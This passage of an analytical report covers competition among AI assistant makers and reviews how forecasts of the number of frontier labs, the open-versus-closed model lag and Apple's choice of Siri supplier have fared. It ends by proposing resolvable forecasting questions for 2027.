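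Microsoft's Copilot router could also help small developers, because they could win one kind of work without matching the leaders at everything. So far, though, the router chooses only among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Do defaults change which assistant people use?

No published study appears to have measured this. The figures in the Google case offer only indirect evidence.

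OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 3 per cent for Claude. Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot shared the remaining 5 per cent, although Microsoft had built Copilot into its Edge browser and Bing search engine. Google's own estimates for March 2025 were:

| Assistant | Queries a day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
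| Meta AI | Over 200 million |
| Gemini | About 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

ChatGPT led by a wide margin, though few devices came with it as the main assistant. People will evidently install an app they like, which weakens the comparison with search. Meta AI came second even though its models were well behind the frontier, probably because Meta had put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Placement therefore seems to bring a weaker assistant many users without making it the leader.

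Both sets of figures come from companies that compete in this market, and they predate Siri AI. They also do not show what people would have used if their phones had come with a different assistant. But people sometimes bypass a default. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

A more informative test than market shares alone may now be possible. Siri AI reached iPhones in the United States in September 2026 but is not available on those in the European Union. If defaults matter a great deal, iPhone owners' use of ChatGPT should have fallen in the United States compared with the European Union. Other differences between the two markets would complicate the comparison.

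### The xAI suit against Apple and OpenAI

Two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They said that an exclusive arrangement had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone, so only ChatGPT benefited from billions of requests from iPhone users while competitors struggled to grow. In the complaint, which is quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), the companies also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. Apple and OpenAI deny the claims and say that the arrangement was never exclusive.

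In January 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. He said the companies had other ways to investigate whether Apple could have built Grok, xAI's chatbot, into the iPhone.

Apple left the case in September 2026 after a confidential settlement, so it is unknown whether Apple promised Grok a place in Siri. The court later refused to let OpenAI see the terms, finding them irrelevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

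OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the rest of the case in its favour without a trial. Musk's companies say a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how much of the market it closed to rivals (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). If the judge refuses, the trial will begin on 15 March 2027 and last three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

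xAI reached the frontier despite its exclusion from Siri and nearly took the lead in July 2025, though Grok had about a sixteenth of ChatGPT's daily queries that March. Investors' money let xAI train a strong model without many users, but a developer that depends on revenue from customers would be more vulnerable to such an exclusion.

### Regulators and phone assistants

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for the largest technology platforms, lists virtual assistants among the ten kinds of service it can cover. But *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the European Commission had never designated one. European broadcasters asked the Commission in March to designate assistants including Siri. In its April review of the law, the Commission found it well suited to the rise of AI and saw no need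 to amend it.

The Commission can still act through Apple's operating system, which the law already covers. It is in a dispute with Apple over Siri AI, involving a rule meant to open the phone to several developers. For now, the rule has left European iPhone owners without Apple's new assistant and without deeper access for its rivals.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for their conduct. Japan's smartphone competition law took full effect that December. Apple then let iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button, which normally opens Siri, to another company's voice assistant.

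## How have forecasts of the gap and the number of frontier developers fared?

Since 2023, forecasters have tried to predict how many developers would be at the frontier, how far the rest would trail and whose models the platforms would choose. Some of these forecasts can now be checked. Forecasts of gaps and counts have fared worse than forecasts of benchmark scores, often because nobody had defined beforehand what to measure. On benchmark scores, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for five tests in 2025 were about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

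### Six frontier labs by the end of 2025

In May 2023, three users of the forecasting site Metaculus posted the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). Metaculus combines its users' answers into one estimate, which barely moved. It was 6.09 labs when 32 people had answered, 5.56 in September 2025 with 52, and 6 late that year with 67. The range around the last figure was 4.6 to 8.1.

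The definition of a frontier lab rested on training compute. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of a related Metaculus question that opened on the same day, names the frontier labs of 28 April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them with about ten times more training compute. (Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money.)

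A lab could pass such a test and still have a weak model. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved yes in September 2023, when no other developer was within 5 points of OpenAI on Epoch's index. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes in May 2024, when the best Chinese models were 14 months behind by Epoch's measure. Metaculus users had put the two outcomes at 85 and 83 per cent, so they forecast well under the questions' rules.

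It is unclear what number Metaculus settled on for the end of 2025. Six is plausible if developers are counted by computing power, because xAI, the fifth-largest developer, had about a third as much as OpenAI at the time. If they are counted by capability, six was about double the actual number, since three developers were within 8 points of the leader on 31 December 2025. By April 2026, there were seven.

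Forecasters also had trouble with open models. Late in 2024, the Metaculus forecast for *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* was 15 per cent for 2025. The answer was yes, according to the question's later record (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). Metaculus annulled the 2026 part, so forecasts for that year did not count.

### A trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

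For each date, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, took the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and measured how much earlier closed models had first reached it. A straight line through this lag since the summer of 2024, extended about six months beyond the time of writing, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not take the date seriously and joked that readers should cash in their pensions and move to a remote island. The post's second line, which showed the average gap across 18 benchmarks, was flat at just under five months.

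On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the firm's Progress Index. The flat line was therefore closer than the falling one, though still nearly two months too high. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was almost six months behind.

The line was misleading partly because the lag grows between a follower's releases and drops with each one. Suppose a follower releases a model every three months and its average lag behind the leader stays constant. Five monthly readings of its lag might be 4, 2, 3, 4 and 2 months. The best-fitting straight line through them falls by 0.2 months every month and reaches zero 13 months after the last reading. It slopes down only because the first reading comes just before a release and the last comes just after one.

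Dborin's data covered about two years and several releases, so this effect probably accounts for only part of the slope. The line also had no lower limit. If an open-weight model matched the best closed model every 90 days and a closed developer moved ahead again the next day, the lag would still climb from zero to nearly 90 days each time and average about 45 days. The average would be zero only if open-weight models matched or led the frontier every day.

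Coding explains much of the rest. Open-weight models went from 15 months behind on the coding tests to one or two months behind, while their lag on most of the other tests grew moderately. The line extended the catch-up in coding even though little of that gap was left to close.

Extrapolation can help with some forecasts. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not extend existing trends. Short-run trends in a lag are much less reliable than trends in a benchmark score, because a lag depends on when two groups release their models, while a benchmark score follows one group of models as they improve.

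### Predictions that the gap would grow

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between labs, between countries and between closed and open models within a couple of years. A later post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, quotes this prediction and objects that the gap seemed to be closing. It also criticises such forecasts for neglecting open models.

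The objection has held up if the gap is measured in months, because Epoch's average for open-weight models has risen only from three to four. The gap in points gives Aschenbrenner some support. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 1 point behind the leader in July 2024, while the best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average in early 2026. But the gap was unusually small in July 2024, and part of the increase comes from faster progress at the frontier.

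Nathan Lambert also expects the closed American labs to draw clearly ahead. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says he finds it surprising that their compute advantage had not already widened their lead. He thinks the lead will come from money and users. Developers now train models on long tasks like those customers do in tools such as Claude Code, and a lab with many customers may be able to train directly on their feedback. He expects open models to do well in repetitive automated work instead.

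Several of his bets are specific enough to check, at least in part:

| Lambert's bet | Evidence by early December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight labs keep pace on established benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, less than the other leading open-weight models Raschka measured | Holding |
| Closed models are more useful than their scores suggest | On the rebuilt Intelligence Index, which is harder to train for, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 | Some support |
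| Chinese open-weight labs have trouble raising money, perhaps from late 2026 | Four Chinese developers raised about $27 billion in the first eight months of the year | No sign yet |
| Funding trouble shows up in capability three to nine months later | No funding trouble so far | Not due |
| The United States slowly regains ground in the use of open models from early 2027 | Amazon and Thinking Machines have released open-weight models | Not due |

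Lambert also bets that restrictions on distillation will not decide the balance, but Tom's Hardware estimated in November 2026 that they might matter a good deal. Its starting point was an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It suggested that the gap could grow to about nine months if a crackdown on distillation came on top of the chip restrictions.

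That forecast can't be tested as it stands, because it gives no date, index or averaging period, and "up to nine months" would also cover a lag of four. The size of the predicted change also depends on the measure. Nine months would be about triple the 93-day lag on the Progress Index, but only one month more than the eight months by which CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro behind earlier in 2026. Epoch put the average lag for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 at seven months, and the longest at 14.

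Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking skill, but Tom's Hardware also cites this estimate as evidence of a general gap.

### Hits that depend on the grader

The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a hit rate of 48 per cent if partial hits are treated as misses.

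One of the hits was a 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard. The report counted it because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web-development board in July 2026. The prediction missed by a stricter test that State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set earlier. That test ruled out "a narrow subtask win" and required the result to cover broad capability and last through routine updates.

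The same thing happened with a prediction that a major lab would return to publishing frontier models. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* set a test in advance, and its strong version required a major frontier lab to release or promise a model at or near the frontier. The prediction was counted as correct because of releases by Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment from Reflection AI, but none of the three had a model within 8 points of the leader in August 2026.

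The grades are published with reasons, so readers can disagree with them. But forecasters who interpret a forecast's wording after seeing the result tend to grade generously.

### Whose model would power Siri?

In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple executives considered Anthropic's technology the most promising for Siri after several rounds of testing (quoted in Reece, 2025). Traders on one prediction market bet on whether Apple would announce by 31 December that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would improve or power Siri. Struct, a site that displays such trades, shows 223 traders and $45,000 of trading. The latest "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent each.

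The traders were right that no such announcement would come, but the market left out Google, which won the deal with Apple. Including Google would not have changed the result, because the two companies announced their deal on 12 January 2026, twelve days after the deadline.

Gruber, who had tried the leading assistants, saw Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT as close to one another and Siri as at least two generations behind all of them. Forecasters could therefore be confident that Apple needed a supplier, but comparing capabilities gave them little help in predicting which one it would pick.

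By May 2026 it was public that Google was Apple's supplier, and traders worried instead about how Apple would word its announcement. In Manifold's *Will Apple announce Gemini-powered Siri features at WWDC 2026 (June 8-12)?*, ten traders put the chance at 76 per cent. The market's creator had ruled that Apple must name Gemini for the market to resolve yes, and one automated trader argued that the main risk was Apple leaving the name out. FOX LA's *Apple unveils Siri AI, new intelligence features at WWDC* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi did name it, describing a deep collaboration with Google that drew on the technology behind Gemini. A strict reader could still object that the market required Apple to say its features use Gemini, while Federighi told reporters the same day that Apple uses none of Google's assistant.

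Traders in Manifold's *Binding agreement of acquisition or merger between Apple and AI company* market gave Apple a 9 per cent chance of buying Perplexity before July 2026, a 6 per cent chance of buying Mistral and a 2 per cent chance of buying Anthropic.

The State of AI Report made a different mistake in 2024, when it predicted that Apple's research on models for its own devices would drive personal AI forward. Its *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* explains that Apple's papers were good but weren't much evidence of whether the company could ship a strong assistant. It sums up the forecast as "right trend, wrong protagonist", which also describes the Siri market.

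### How to make a better forecast

The measure has to be chosen before judging the forecasts, because a forecast that the gap will grow can be right if the gap is measured in points but wrong if it is measured in months. A forecast of the number of frontier developers also needs a definition of how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. The number of labs at the end of 2025 could be three or six, depending on whether "frontier" refers to capability or compute.

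A single release can change the lag by more than three months overnight, so it is safer to forecast the average running lag over a year than the lag on one day.

Trends in compute and revenue deserve more weight than any single release because they change more slowly and usually shift before a lab's models do. If Lambert is right, a lab's money problems show up in its models three to nine months later, which gives forecasters some warning.

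FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to forecast when six new labs led by well-known researchers will each have a frontier model. For labs that release models, that means a place in the top five on a recognised index. The median dates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, and 2036 to 2039 for the other three. The dates are this late mainly because the labs have limited resources. Even the best-equipped of the six is on course for about 1 gigawatt of computing power by the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for 10 gigawatts.

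The ranges are very wide, and the one for Safe Superintelligence runs from November 2027 to July 2039. A new lab can also be much faster. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Metaculus forecasters gave a 45 per cent chance that, before 2030, two or three new labs would become leading labs within two years of being founded, and a 41 per cent chance that one or none would. Resources are a good starting point for a forecast, but a large advantage in compute had not widened the measured lag by mid-2026, which surprised Lambert.

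### Three questions for 2027

A forecasting question needs a named source and a rule for every edge case. Traders in Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* argued over whether DeepSeek's R1 qualified, because the market relied on "well-accepted metrics and user opinions". A question can also fail if it depends on an official finding that may never come. Metaculus annulled a question on whether the US government would deem that a model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, although forecasters had put the chance at 90 per cent (*Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained*, 2024).

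Some forecasting questions have clearer rules for resolution. Accrue lists a market on which company has the best model at the end of a month, and ties go to whichever name comes first in the alphabet, which is arbitrary but unambiguous. A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative about training runs of 10^27 FLOP gives developers' statements priority over Epoch's estimates and names a fallback if Epoch stops publishing them. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will lead a major index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with a day tied for first counting as half. It estimates a 35 to 45 per cent chance that one leads at all, but only a 13 per cent chance that it leads for that long.

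The three questions below all use the Epoch Capabilities Index, as published on 31 January 2028, with these rules:

- Only the published point scores count, and later revisions do not change the answer.
- A model counts from the release date in Epoch's table. Models open only to selected customers do not count.
- A model belongs to the developer that Epoch names. If Epoch names two, it counts for neither.
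- A developer's running lag is the number of days since another developer first released a model that scores higher than its best one. The leader's lag is zero.
- If Epoch changes the scale, the scores are converted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
- If Epoch publishes no table in January 2028, the questions are void.

**How many developers will be at the frontier in 2027?** The count on the last day of each month includes the leader and every other developer with a running lag of 183 days or less. The answer is the median of the 12 counts, so a release on 30 December cannot decide it. The number has ranged from three to seven since mid-2024, so five is a sensible starting forecast.

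**Will the lag of the best Chinese model average more than 270 days in 2027?** The average is based on how far the highest-scoring model from any developer headquartered in mainland China on 1 January 2027 lags behind developers elsewhere on each day of the year. The result would test the nine-month estimate. The threshold is demanding. If the lag were 93 days on 1 January and no Chinese developer released a better model all year, the average would be 275 days.

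**Will Apple, Amazon, Microsoft or Samsung have its own frontier model for at least half of 2027?** The answer is yes if, on at least six of the 12 month-ends, one or more of them has its own model within 8 points of the highest score. All four license models from others, and none had a model of its own within 8 points in August 2026. The question is not about whose model runs inside an assistant, because the contracts are secret. Amazon may already be close, since Ergo's lag of 175 days on Artificial Analysis's index would equal about 7 points at Epoch's trend of 14 points a year.
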